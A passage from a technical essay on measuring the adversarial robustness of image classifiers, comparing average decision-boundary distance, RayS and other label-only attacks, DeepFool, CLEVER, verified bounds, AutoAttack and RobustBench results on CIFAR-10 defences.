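The four test images from the first section have distances 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10. At ε = 8/255, a perfect minimum-norm attack succeeds on the first two, and their average distortion is 0.01. At ε = 0.05, it succeeds on the first three, and their average distortion is 0.02. The mean distance over all four images is 0.04 for any ε.

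Average distortion can also fall when a model improves. Suppose two images have distances 0.01 and 0.03, and better training increases the second distance to 0.05. At ε = 8/255, the average distortion drops from 0.02 to 0.01 because it no longer includes the second image, while the mean distance rises from 0.02 to 0.03.

With fixed-ε attacks such as PGD, the number says even less, because these attacks tend to use the whole permitted change. In Chen and Gu's tests their distortions were all very close to the limit of 0.031. Guo, Bao and colleagues (2021), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness*, measured distortion relative to each image's own norm. For L∞ PGD on CIFAR-10 it was 5.4% on an undefended network and 6.0% on the best-defended one, although the two networks had robust accuracies of 0% and 55.5%. (Guo and colleagues use distortion to judge how visible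 the changes are, which is a more sensible use for it.)

Chen and Gu add that a hard-label attack's ADBD is always larger than its average distortion. This is true if images that the model already gets wrong count as successes at distance zero, but it can be false if they don't count as successes. For example, with distances 0, 0, 0.03 and 0.04 and a limit of 0.031, the ADBD over all four images is 0.0175, but the average distortion is 0.03 because only the third image counts as a success.

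### What the released code counts

Chen and Gu's paper defines ADBD as the average distance from all test examples to their nearest decision boundaries. Read literally, this definition gives a misclassified image a positive distance, because that image also lies some distance from a boundary. Chen and Gu's released code instead searches for any label other than the correct one, which a misclassified image has from the start.

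Suppose the network labels an unaltered image of a cat "dog". If every midpoint of the first binary search also has a wrong label, the 16 halvings reduce the L∞ radius from 1 to 1/65,536, or about 0.000015. Every later direction passes the fast check and halves the radius at least once more, so the image soon counts as practically zero in the average. The code never queries the unaltered image, so if a ray passes through the "cat" region, the search can stop on the far side of it and record too large a radius. Later directions will usually correct this.

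ADBD is therefore a product:

ADBD = (ordinary accuracy) × (mean distance over correctly classified images)

Suppose two models are tested on ten images. Model A classifies nine correctly, each with a boundary distance of 0.040, so its ADBD is 0.036. Model B classifies eight correctly, each with a distance of 0.044, so its ADBD is 0.0352. Model A ranks higher, even though model B has the larger distance on every image it classifies correctly.

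Dividing ADBD by accuracy reverses the order of two models on Chen and Gu's online leaderboard, which ranks 16 defended CIFAR-10 models by ADBD over all 10,000 test images. The original adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues has an accuracy of 87.1% and an ADBD of 0.0344, while a faster version of adversarial training has 83.8% and 0.0334. Dividing by accuracy gives 0.0395 for the original and 0.0399 for the fast version. This is the only clear reversal among the 16 models, whose accuracies all lie between 83.8% and 91.9%. Reversals could be more common among models with very different accuracies.

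Averaging over only correctly classified images is also flawed, because it scores each model on different images. If a model has distances of 0.05 and 0.01 on two images, the mean is 0.03. If the model gets worse and misclassifies the second image, the mean over correctly classified images rises to 0.05, while ADBD falls to 0.025, as it should.

One solution is to use only images that every model classifies correctly. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers, excluded each model's misclassified images from a sample of 1,000. It then repeated the analysis on the 327 images that all 18 models got right, and the results were consistent. However, this restriction discards about two-thirds of the sample, and the remaining images are probably the easy ones. Reporting accuracy and the mean distance over correct images separately seems better to me than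 reporting either average alone, and their product is still ADBD.

### Three attacks, three values

Chen and Gu estimated ADBD with Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump and RayS on five CIFAR-10 networks that their developers had trained to resist attacks. They drew 1,000 test images and allowed up to 40,000 queries per image. One network used the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and the others used later variants of it:

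| Training method | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 0.202 | 0.060 | 0.038 |
| TRADES | 0.196 | 0.064 | 0.040 |
| Adversarial interpolation | 0.169 | 0.049 | 0.031 |
| Feature scattering | 0.175 | 0.048 | 0.030 |
| Sensible adversarial training | 0.170 | 0.044 | 0.029 |

The three numbers in each row estimate the same quantity. For the adversarially trained network, the largest is more than five times the smallest. Apart from sampling error, all three are upper bounds, so the smallest is closest to the true value. An evaluator who used only Sign-OPT would conclude that the average image withstands changes more than six times the usual limit.

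The attacks differ less in how they rank the networks than in the distances they estimate. HopSkipJump and RayS put the five networks in the same order, because HopSkipJump's estimate is between 1.5 and 1.6 times RayS's for each. An attack that overestimates every model's distance by the same factor still ranks the models correctly. Sign-OPT's estimates range from 4.9 to 5.9 times RayS's, which is enough variation to put adversarial training ahead of TRADES and move adversarial interpolation from third place to last. All three attacks still give the first two networks larger distances than the other three.

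The steady ratio between HopSkipJump and RayS comes from five networks of the same general design, and it could change on a defence that hinders one attack more than the other. Sampling error also matters for the smallest gaps. If the distances have a standard deviation of about 0.03, the standard error with 1,000 images is about 0.001, as large as the gaps between the last three networks. The leaderboard's runs on the full test set gave 0.0305, 0.0301 and 0.0288 for these three, in the same order.

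### Why a flat curve proves little

Chen and Gu plot ADBD against the number of RayS iterations and report that it stays stable after about 10,000. This stability does not necessarily mean that RayS has found the nearest boundary.

In the released code, each iteration tests one direction. RayS finishes its first pass over the single-number flips after 6,655 directions and its second after another 3,072, for a total of 9,727. The curve therefore flattens around when RayS has tried each single flip twice. By then, most images have probably reached a direction that no single flip improves.

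After a full pass without an improvement, RayS starts the next pass from the same direction and radius, so it submits the same images and a deterministic classifier returns the same labels. More queries therefore cannot help, and the curve stays flat whether the nearest error is at the recorded distance or at half of it. A closer error may lie along a direction that differs in two signs at once, between the sign directions, or before a second boundary crossing that the fast check skipped.

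The PGD results show that RayS misses some of these errors. On the adversarially trained network, robust accuracy was 50.6% under PGD and 54.0% under RayS. So on at least 34 of the 1,000 images, PGD found an error within 0.031 and RayS did not, which means the true ADBD is lower than RayS's estimate.

Restarting the search from a direction other than the all-ones vector would test the estimate better than running it longer, because a new start can lead to a different local optimum.

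Setting the query limit too low causes a separate error. Chen and Gu warn that lowering it can make ADBD inaccurate, and for quick checks they recommend using 1,000 images instead of all 10,000. This is the better way to save queries because using fewer images adds random error in both directions, while using fewer queries per image always raises the estimate. The limit also has to grow with the size of the input. For an ImageNet image, RayS needs more than 300,000 directions to try each flip once, so a curve that looks flat at 40,000 queries would not be evidence of even a local optimum.

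### Distances from gradients

Measuring robustness by an average distance is older than RayS. *DeepFool* (2015) introduced both the attack of that name and an average of the distances it finds. In the attack's linear approximation of the network, the distance to every other class has a simple formula. For L∞ and a class j, it is

(F(x)_c − F(x)_j) / ‖∇F(x)_c − ∇F(x)_j‖₁

where c is the original prediction. Suppose "cat" leads "dog" by 0.6 and "deer" by 0.5, and the gradient differences have L1 norms of 20 and 10. The approximate distances are 0.03 to "dog" and 0.05 to "deer", so the attack moves towards "dog", although "deer" has the higher score. It then computes new gradients and repeats until the label changes.

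For a linear classifier with two classes, the first step reaches the nearest boundary exactly. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) points out that this is not guaranteed for a neural network. The distance also depends slightly on where the evaluator measures it, because in practice the attack goes a little past the boundary to make sure the label is wrong. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives a typical factor of 1.02, which adds 2% to the distance.

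Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2023), in *Not So Robust After All*, write DeepFool's average robustness as

(1/n) · Σ ‖r(xᵢ)‖₂ / ‖xᵢ‖₂

where r(xᵢ) is the change that DeepFool finds. Dividing by the norm of the image makes the result a relative distance. A change of length 0.3 counts as 0.01 for an image with norm 30, but as 0.02 for a darker image with norm 15. ADBD has no such division, so the two averages are on different scales even when both use L∞.

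DeepFool's robustness measure, like ADBD, depends on the attack used to compute it. For the same classifiers, *DeepFool* reports average perturbations five times smaller than an earlier method's and, on ImageNet, ten times smaller than FGSM's. The earlier attacks therefore made the classifiers look five to ten times more robust than DeepFool did.

#### Mean distance during training

In *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Mickisch, Assion and colleagues used DeepFool to track the mean distance to the decision boundary during training. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), they measured L2 and L∞ distances for 1,000 training images and 1,000 test images. If DeepFool failed on an image, they added random noise and tried again until it succeeded, so every image had a distance.

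With ordinary training on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, the mean distance jumped after the first epoch and then declined while the test error was still falling. Training and test images had similar distances throughout. With adversarial training the decline was much weaker, and on MNIST the mean L∞ distance rose. Mickisch and colleagues conclude that ordinary training moves the boundary towards the images. But DeepFool gives only an upper bound on the distance, so the decline could also mean that DeepFool works better on a trained network than on a half-trained one. Mickisch and colleagues recommend checking the distances with other attacks or with formal verification.

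Mickisch and colleagues' average treats misclassified images differently from Chen and Gu's code. DeepFool searches for any change from the network's own prediction, so a cat that the network labels "dog" contributes its distance to the edge of the "dog" region. Mickisch and colleagues found that misclassified images lie much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, so the two conventions give similar averages when errors are rare. With many errors the averages can differ considerably, and under Mickisch and colleagues' convention a model scores higher the farther its misclassified images lie from the boundary.

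### Is ADBD valid only for hard-label attacks?

Chen and Gu make this claim in two forms. The narrower one is that ADBD is not valid for attacks that search for any error within a fixed ε, because these attacks cannot find the nearest boundary for every image. This is correct. PGD at ε = 8/255 gives no distance when it fails to cause an error, and when it succeeds, the error it finds is usually near the limit even if there is a much closer one.

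The RayS paper calls average decision-boundary distance (ADBD) "only valid for hard-label attacks". This is too broad, because DeepFool uses gradients and also returns a distance for each input, under L∞ as well as L2. The L∞ average of Mickisch and colleagues is the same quantity as ADBD, except in how it treats misclassified images. Nanda and colleagues likewise use DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack to get upper bounds on the boundary distance.

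Even PGD can supply distances if the evaluator runs it repeatedly. If it succeeds on an image at ε = 0.04 but fails at 0.02, the next run uses 0.03, and ten such halvings locate the smallest successful ε to within 0.00002. Guo and colleagues use a similar measure, EBD-2, which counts the small gradient steps needed to change the label. With steps of 0.0005, changing the label took an average of 8.6 steps on their undefended CIFAR-10 network and 61.0 on their best-defended one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the mean L∞ distances are therefore at most 0.0043 and 0.0305.

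Measuring ADBD requires an attack that minimises distance, whether it uses labels, scores or gradients. Using only labels does not guarantee that an attack measures ADBD. For example, the version of RayS for undefended models skips misclassified images and by default stops as soon as it gets within ε, so the average distance it prints is an average distortion rather than ADBD.

Chen and Gu note that an evaluator can estimate ADBD even when a system reveals only labels. An evaluator with full access can also run a gradient-based attack and keep the smaller distance for each image. Suppose RayS finds distances of 0.030 and 0.050 for two images, and DeepFool finds 0.040 and 0.035. The averages are 0.040 for RayS and 0.0375 for DeepFool, but the smaller distances average 0.0325, which is a better estimate than either attack gives alone.

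### Random directions

Guo and colleagues also use a measure that involves no optimisation, the Empirical Boundary Distance (EBD). They draw a set of random directions at right angles to each other, move the image along each one until the label changes, and keep the shortest distance. They then average these distances over the images.

Searching random directions greatly overestimates the boundary distance in high dimensions. If the boundary is flat and the evaluator tries 1,000 random directions on a CIFAR-10 image, the best direction has a cosine of only about 0.06 with the normal, so the L2 distance along it is about 17 times the true distance. EBD is therefore closer to a measure of resistance to random noise, and neural networks can withstand a lot of random noise and still be easy to attack.

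On CIFAR-10, EBD still separated the undefended network (3.5) from the four defended ones (9.0 to 10.0). On ImageNet it was misleading, because the undefended network scored 35.2, higher than three of the four defended networks. The highest score, 45.2, belonged to a network with 0.4% robust accuracy against L∞ PGD. On EBD-2, which follows the gradient, that network scored only 3.0 steps, compared with 19.9 for the best network.

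### CLEVER: an estimated lower bound

All the distances so far come from label changes that an attack or a search found, so they can be too large but not too small. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) instead introduced the CLEVER score, which estimates a radius within which no error exists.

The idea is to limit how fast the scores can change. Let the predicted class c lead class j by some margin at the input x. If the margin cannot fall by more than L_j per unit of distance, then class j cannot overtake c within a distance of

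(F(x)_c − F(x)_j) / L_j

and the smallest such value over all classes j is a lower bound on the boundary distance. For L∞ distance, L_j is the largest L1 norm that the gradient of the margin reaches anywhere in a ball around x. (If the result is larger than the ball, the bound is the radius of the ball.) With a margin of 2 and a largest gradient norm of 50, no change smaller than 0.04 can make j the predicted class. DeepFool's formula looks almost the same, but it uses the gradient at a single point, while the lower bound needs the steepest gradient in the whole ball.

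CLEVER can't check every point in the ball, so it computes gradients at randomly sampled points and uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest gradient norm. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the manual of a software library that includes CLEVER, describes the score for one target class at a time. For untargeted attacks, the score is the minimum over all wrong classes.

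Weng and colleagues found that CLEVER scores ranked networks by robustness in the same order as the distances found by strong attacks. In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), a seven-layer CIFAR network had average L2 scores of 0.057 and 0.051 under two versions of the method, while Carlini and Wagner's attack found errors at an average distance of 0.310. If the scores are valid lower bounds, the true average distance is between the CLEVER score and the attack's distance, which is five or six times as large.

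Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that CLEVER's estimate of a bound is not itself a bound. If the random samples miss a steep region, the estimated slope is too low and the score too high. Gradient masking makes this worse. For example, rounding a network's scores to two decimal places makes them change in steps instead of smoothly. The gradient is then zero at almost every sampled point, so CLEVER returns the largest value it can. The rounding hardly moves the boundary, though, so it would barely affect a label-only attack.

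The same problem makes one of Weng and colleagues' results hard to interpret. They report that defensive distillation improved the CLEVER score, but distillation makes gradients vanish, which could have raised the score without moving the boundary.

### Verified lower bounds

Formal verification replaces CLEVER's estimate with a certificate, so the lower bound holds whatever attack anyone invents later.

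Some verifiers produce the proof by translating the network into a large set of logical or linear constraints and having a solver search for a violation. Weng and colleagues noted in 2018 that this was feasible only for very small networks. A faster method calculates the most that each layer can magnify a change and multiplies the results. The product is a slope limit that always holds but is often much too high. For example, if two layers can each magnify a change tenfold, the product is 100, but the second layer may hardly magnify the change that the first layer magnifies most. The real limit might be 20, in which case the certified radius would be a fifth of what the real limit would allow.

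Garaev and colleagues left certified defences out of their tests because the experiments they cite used perturbations no larger than 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit.

A verified radius is a lower bound on the true distance to the decision boundary, and the distance found by an attack is an upper bound. If a verifier proves that an image is safe up to 0.004 and RayS finds an error at 0.012, the true distance is between the two. The size of the gap shows how much remains unknown, but not which bound is looser. A stronger attack might find an error at 0.005, or a better verifier might prove safety up to 0.011. If the gap is small, both bounds are close to the true distance for that image.

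The mean verified radius over all test images, with misclassified images counted as zero, is a lower bound on the true average decision-boundary distance (ADBD), and the mean attack distance is an upper bound. Suppose one model's bounds are 0.010 and 0.038 and another's are 0.012 and 0.040. Both of the second model's bounds are higher, but the intervals overlap, so either model could have the larger true ADBD. The bounds prove which is larger only if one model's lower bound exceeds the other's upper bound. Chen and Gu report upper bounds of 0.040 for TRADES and 0.038 for adversarial training but no lower bounds for any of their five networks, so these results don't prove which of the two has the larger true ADBD.

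## RayS as a check on adversarially trained models

An attacker who has a model's weights can do everything a label-only attacker can, including run RayS, so a good white-box attack should find at least as many errors as RayS. Chen and Gu compared RayS with white-box attacks on the five CIFAR-10 networks whose boundary distances they had measured. On three of the networks, the white-box attack PGD found far fewer errors than RayS, and those networks were much less robust than their developers had claimed.

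### Five defences and nine attacks

All five networks are wide versions of ResNet trained on altered images. One used standard adversarial training, and another used TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary loss that grows when the network's predictions change within ε of an image. The other three used newer defences, each published with a claim of state-of-the-art robust accuracy. Sensible adversarial training stops altering a training image as soon as the network misclassifies it, feature scattering creates the alterations without using labels, and adversarial interpolation changes the labels as well as the images.

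Chen and Gu set ε to 0.031 and used the same 1,000 images and limit of 40,000 queries as for the boundary distances. They ran PGD with a step size of 0.007, using both cross-entropy and the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss. The CW loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, so it is positive exactly when the model misclassifies the image. They also ran two score-based attacks, SignHunter and Square Attack. SignHunter estimates the signs of the gradient and uses cross-entropy, while Square Attack changes random square patches of the image and uses the CW loss.

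The table gives robust accuracy in percent, so a lower number means a stronger attack:

| Attack | Attacker sees | Adversarial training | TRADES | Sensible | Feature scattering | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.4 | 85.4 | 91.9 | 91.3 | 91.0 |
| PGD, 20 steps | weights | 51.1 | 56.5 | 62.1 | 72.8 | 75.6 |
| PGD, 100 steps | weights | 50.6 | 56.3 | 60.1 | 70.4 | 75.3 |
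| PGD with CW loss, 20 steps | weights | 51.8 | 55.6 | 59.7 | 57.2 | 69.2 |
| PGD with CW loss, 100 steps | weights | 51.5 | 55.3 | 57.9 | 54.8 | 68.9 |
| SignHunter | scores | 50.9 | 56.1 | 61.9 | 67.3 | 73.6 |
| Square Attack | scores | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.2 | 55.3 | 69.0 |
| Sign-OPT | labels | 85.1 | 84.0 | 88.2 | 87.1 | 84.2 |
| HopSkipJump | labels | 76.8 | 71.6 | 66.6 | 70.0 | 70.5 |
| RayS | labels | 54.0 | 57.3 | 42.5 | 44.5 | 46.9 |

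On adversarial training and TRADES, RayS was slightly weaker than 100-step PGD, leaving 3.4 and 1.0 points more accuracy. On the newer defences it was much stronger. It left 17.6 points less than 100-step PGD on the sensible network, 25.9 less on feature scattering and 28.4 less on interpolation. (Chen and Gu put the drop for feature scattering at 28%, but that figure compares RayS with only 20 steps of PGD.)

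Interpolation looks like the best defence under 100-step PGD and adversarial training the worst, but RayS reverses this ranking. TRADES and adversarial training rank highest under RayS and also on average boundary distance.

On at least 284 of the 1,000 images, RayS found a change within 0.031 that fooled the interpolation network where 100-step PGD had found none. Anyone can confirm each case by measuring the change and submitting the altered image to the network once, so the reversal doesn't depend on trusting RayS.

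Not every label-only attack would have revealed the problem. Sign-OPT left accuracy at 84% or higher on every network. HopSkipJump provided some evidence of it, lowering accuracy 4.8 points further than 100-step PGD on interpolation and 0.4 points further on feature scattering.

### Do surrogate losses explain the gap?

Chen and Gu explain that a surrogate loss can fail to reflect how close a correctly classified image is to being misclassified. Suppose a network gives each of two altered cat images a probability of 0.40 for "cat". For the first image, it gives "dog" 0.38. For the second, it spreads the remaining 0.60 evenly over the other nine classes, about 0.067 each. The first image is much closer to being misclassified, but cross-entropy is −log 0.40 ≈ 0.92 for both because it depends only on the probability of "cat".

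The CW loss differs between these two images because it compares "cat" with the best wrong class. Chen and Gu write that similar examples exist for the CW loss but don't give one. One would be a pair of images where "cat" leads by 1 at both, but the lead shrinks by 50 per unit of distance at the first and by 10 at the second. The CW loss is the same for both images, but the boundary is 0.02 away from the first and 0.1 away from the second.

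RayS avoids this problem by comparing only boundary radii, without using a loss function. If one direction reaches an error at a radius of 0.03 and another at 0.04, the first error is closer.

The results partly fit this explanation, since attacks with the same loss performed similarly even when they had different access to the network. Across all five networks, 100-step PGD and the score-based attack with the same loss were never more than 3.1 points apart. Changing the loss could make a much larger difference. On feature scattering, 100-step PGD and SignHunter, which both use cross-entropy, left accuracy at 70.4% and 67.3%, while PGD with the CW loss and Square Attack left it at 54.8% and 55.3%.

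On feature scattering, the CW loss lowered robust accuracy by 15.6 points, closing 60% of the gap in robust accuracy between 100-step PGD and RayS. It closed 23% of the gap on interpolation and only 13% on the sensible network. Either the CW loss was also misleading on those two networks, as Chen and Gu suggest, or something else was hindering the gradient attacks.

The explanation is also too general. Cross-entropy ignores the wrong classes on every network, yet PGD with cross-entropy beat RayS on the models trained with adversarial training and TRADES. Chen and Gu call their explanation partial and add that misjudged images matter most when an attack is likely to get stuck, but they don't identify what makes PGD get stuck on the newer networks in particular.

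Boundary radius can also misrank directions as starting points for further search, even though it correctly ranks the errors an attack has already found. Suppose one direction has a radius of 0.040 that another sign flip would reduce to 0.025, while a second direction has a radius of 0.038 that no flip would reduce. RayS keeps the second direction and never finds the error at 0.025.

### AutoAttack's four attacks

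AutoAttack, the combined test that Croce and Hein ran on more than 50 models, can separate these explanations because it includes gradient attacks with different losses and one attack that uses no gradients. It counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail.

Two of the four are versions of APGD, or Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. Its update adds momentum to ordinary PGD:

z = Π( xₖ + η · sign(∇L(xₖ)) )

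xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + 0.75·(z − xₖ) + 0.25·(xₖ − xₖ₋₁) )

The step size η starts at 2ε, enough to cross the whole permitted range in one step. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check increased the loss, or if η didn't change at the last check and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best image so far.

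One version of APGD uses cross-entropy. The other uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein designed to be unaffected by the scale of the scores. If z_y is the score of the correct class before softmax, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores, the basic form is

DLR = −( z_y − max z_i over i ≠ y ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

With scores of 10 for "cat", 8 for "dog" and 2 for "deer", the loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 2) = −0.25. Multiplying every score by 1,000 doesn't change this loss, but it would make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish.

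AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which aims at one wrong class at a time. It runs the attack for the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10.

The third attack, FAB, is a minimum-norm attack, so it tries to keep the total change to the input small. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and moves towards it. It also targets nine classes in turn. The fourth is Square Attack with 5,000 queries, which needs only the model's scores and so works even if the gradient is useless.

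Combining the attacks lowers accuracy further because they often succeed on different images. The sensible network classified 35.9% of images correctly under targeted APGD and 35.4% under FAB, but only 34.2% under all four attacks.

### AutoAttack and RayS on the same weights

The two tests of adversarial training used different weights, so their results are not directly comparable. Chen and Gu retrained the network, while Croce and Hein attacked the original released by Mądry and colleagues. Chen and Gu later also ran RayS on the original and found a robust accuracy of 50.7%, which is the figure to compare with AutoAttack's.

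For the other four defences, both teams used publicly released networks. The clean accuracies in the two papers differ by 0.4 to 1.3 points. The sampling error on Chen and Gu's 1,000 images is about one point, so the figures are consistent with identical weights but don't prove that the weights are the same. The networks' depth and width also match for feature scattering and interpolation.

Chen and Gu describe their online leaderboard as covering all 10,000 test images, but its entries for TRADES, feature scattering and interpolation, including the boundary distances, probably come from the 1,000-image sample used in the earlier test. The clean and robust accuracies for these three defences match that test to the decimal. For most of the other models that Croce and Hein also tested, the leaderboard's clean accuracies match their full-test-set figures. The three entries therefore probably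 don't independently confirm the earlier results.

The next table shows robust accuracy in percent under RayS, under each part of AutoAttack, and under all of AutoAttack together:

| Defence | RayS | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (original) | 50.7 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| TRADES | 57.3 | 55.3 | 53.1 | 53.5 | 59.4 | 53.1 |
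| Sensible | 42.5 | 56.6 | 35.9 | 35.4 | 61.3 | 34.2 |
| Feature scattering | 44.5 | 64.4 | 37.3 | 38.5 | 59.1 | 36.6 |
| Interpolation | 46.9 | 71.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.9 | 36.5 |

AutoAttack used an ε of 0.031 for TRADES and 8/255 (0.0314) for the rest, a difference too small to affect the comparison much.

AutoAttack confirms RayS's main finding that the sensible, feature-scattering and interpolation networks are all less robust than the original adversarially trained one. It also shows that RayS overestimated the robustness of every network by 4 to 10 points.

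The reported robust accuracies of the newer defences were 57.2% for sensible training, 60.6% for feature scattering and 68.7% for interpolation. AutoAttack lowered these by 23, 24 and 32 percentage points, and RayS alone achieved about two-thirds of each reduction. This share may overstate how much of the full drop RayS found, because the true robust accuracies could be lower than those AutoAttack measured.

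RayS also used more computation than AutoAttack. AutoAttack's three gradient attacks take up to 1,900 steps per image, and Square Attack adds up to 5,000 queries. If one gradient step takes about as much computation as three queries, AutoAttack's total is equivalent to at most about 11,000 queries, roughly a quarter of RayS's 40,000. AutoAttack is therefore the better choice for an evaluator who has the weights and only wants robust accuracy at a fixed ε.

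### Gradient masking

AutoAttack's results also help settle the question about surrogate losses. Untargeted APGD with cross-entropy left robust accuracy at 56.6% on the sensible network, 64.4% on feature scattering and 71.4% on interpolation. Switching to the DLR loss lowered these figures by 8 to 22 points, to 48.4%, 49.0% and 49.4%. Targeting each wrong class in turn with DLR lowered them by about another 12 points, to 35.9%, 37.3% and 37.5%.

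APGD ran once with cross-entropy, five times with untargeted DLR and nine times with targeted DLR, but the extra runs probably explain only a small part of the difference. On the original adversarially trained network, five runs with DLR left accuracy at 46.0%, while a single run with cross-entropy lowered it further, to 44.8%.

Chen and Gu were therefore right that the losses in their tests had steered the white-box attacks in the wrong direction. But not all surrogate losses have this problem, because targeted DLR is one and it beat RayS on all five networks. An untargeted loss also moves the image towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, even if the boundary with another class is closer. RayS avoids this because it accepts any wrong label.

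Gradient masking explains why the losses failed on some networks and not on others. The choice among these three versions of APGD changed robust accuracy by about two points for adversarial training and TRADES, but by 21 to 34 points for the newer defences.

On the sensible network, ordinary PGD with cross-entropy worked best with steps of 2ε, which are large enough to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other. Croce and Hein think that in such cases the defence has probably made the loss unsuitable for normal gradient search, and that PGD with such large steps works more like an informed random search. For most models, the choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. Averaged over 43 networks, accuracy was 54.8% under the best ordinary PGD with cross-entropy, 54.0% under APGD with cross-entropy, and 48.5% under APGD with untargeted DLR.

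The newer defences in Chen and Gu's test still have useful gradients if the attacker chooses the right loss and target. Gradients are less useful against a network with the k-winners-take-all activation, which keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so the scores jump as the image changes. The network's clean accuracy was 79.3%, and FAB didn't reduce it. APGD reduced it to 40.0% with cross-entropy and 32.3% with targeted DLR, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.4%. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack 10,000 queries and ten restarts, accuracy fell to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

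Gradient-free attacks are most useful on networks like this one. Square Attack can still fail if a defence distorts the scores it relies on, but a label-only attack such as RayS doesn't use scores.

### RobustBench and its current standings

Because AutoAttack has no settings to tune, evaluators can apply it identically to every model. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) used it in *RobustBench* to build a public leaderboard covering CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They run the attacks themselves instead of accepting the developers' figures. To save time, they run each attack only on the images for which all previous attacks failed.

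The leaderboard excludes networks that have zero gradients for most inputs, make random choices during classification, or solve an optimisation problem for each input. These designs often block standard attacks without making the network much more robust, and evaluators would have to design a new attack for each one. The rule keeps the rankings meaningful but excludes some of the defences for which a label-only check would be most useful.

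AutoAttack also displays a warning when its result may be unreliable, and the maintainers invite others to submit attacks tailored to particular defences. The leaderboard shows the lowest accuracy that any of these attacks achieved. An additional attack can lower the accuracy only slightly, as it did for the leading CIFAR-10 model in 2021, from 66.58% under AutoAttack to 66.56%.

Croce and colleagues describe RayS as a state-of-the-art hard-label attack, but say that its leaderboard tends to overestimate robust accuracy, even compared with the original papers. The leaderboard gives a higher robust accuracy than the original paper for 12 of its 16 models. For the other four, including all three of the newer defences in Chen and Gu's test, RayS found a lower accuracy than the developers had reported.

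A late-2020 snapshot of RobustBench ranks 46 CIFAR-10 models. TRADES is 19th and the original adversarially trained network is 29th. Feature scattering is 36th, interpolation is 37th and sensible training is 39th.

Croce and colleagues maintain the project's model list, which still used AutoAttack as its standard test in about August 2025. The leading CIFAR-10 model, a very large WideResNet from Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. A network modified with the MeanSparse method was second, with a robust accuracy of 73.10%. The best robust accuracy was 42.66% on CIFAR-100, also at 8/255, and 59.68% on ImageNet at the smaller limit of 4/255. The list covers only publicly downloadable models, and the full leaderboard includes a few more.

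Croce and colleagues have said they would replace AutoAttack if a new standard attack consistently beat it with a similar amount of compute. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) proposes an alternative that uses AutoAttack's component attacks but selects the combination automatically.

### When RayS finds nothing wrong

A reported robust accuracy can be too high even when RayS closely agrees with it. For a network trained with a method called MMA, the developers reported 47.2% and RayS found 47.7%, but AutoAttack lowered the figure to 41.4%, nearly six points below the reported value.

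A large drop in accuracy under RayS is strong evidence that a robustness claim is too high. If RayS lowers a reported accuracy from 60% to 45%, the model's robust accuracy is at most 45%, whatever later attacks find. If RayS fails to lower the figure, the network may be robust, or RayS may have missed adversarial examples. Chen and Gu acknowledge on their leaderboard that, for truly robust models, accuracy can be higher under RayS than under white-box attacks, and they refer readers to AutoAttack for the best available estimates.

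AutoAttack has the same limitation. It left 18.5% robust accuracy on the k-winners-take-all network, but the longer run of Square Attack reduced this to 8.0%. Showing that a network is robust requires a certificate. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST network for which verification had proved a robust accuracy of at least 93.32% at ε = 0.3. AutoAttack left 93.96%, so the true value is between 93.32% and 93.96%.

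## Boundary distance compared with accuracy under attack

Mean boundary distance and robust accuracy both summarise the distances from each test image to the decision boundary. The mean depends on the size of every distance, while robust accuracy depends only on how many are larger than ε. The two measures can therefore rank the same models differently.

### The area under the robustness curve

An image with boundary distance ρ withstands every limit ε below ρ and fails at ρ and beyond. Plotted against ε, its survival is a step of height 1 and length ρ, and the area under that step is ρ:

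ρ = ∫₀^∞ 1{ρ > ε} dε

Averaging over all test images turns the left side into the mean distance. On the right side, the average of the indicator is the share of images with a distance above ε, which is robust accuracy. So

mean distance = ∫₀^∞ (robust accuracy at ε) dε

The mean distance is the area under the robustness curve, and robust accuracy is the height of the curve at one perturbation size. The mean equals the area only if misclassified images count as distance zero, as they do in ADBD. If they had positive distances, they would raise the mean without adding to the area.

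The four test images with distances 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.10 illustrate the identity. Robust accuracy is 75% up to ε = 0.02, 50% from there to 0.04, and 25% from there to 0.10. The areas under the accuracy curve over these three intervals are 0.015, 0.010 and 0.015, which add up to the mean distance of 0.04.

The identity also holds for estimated distances. If an attack overestimates some of them, the measured curve is too high in places, and the extra area equals the error in the mean distance.

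The curve never rises, so any one point on it gives a lower bound on the area under it, and therefore on the mean distance. If robust accuracy is 60% at ε = 0.031, the mean distance is at least 0.6 × 0.031 ≈ 0.019.

### Two models that swap places

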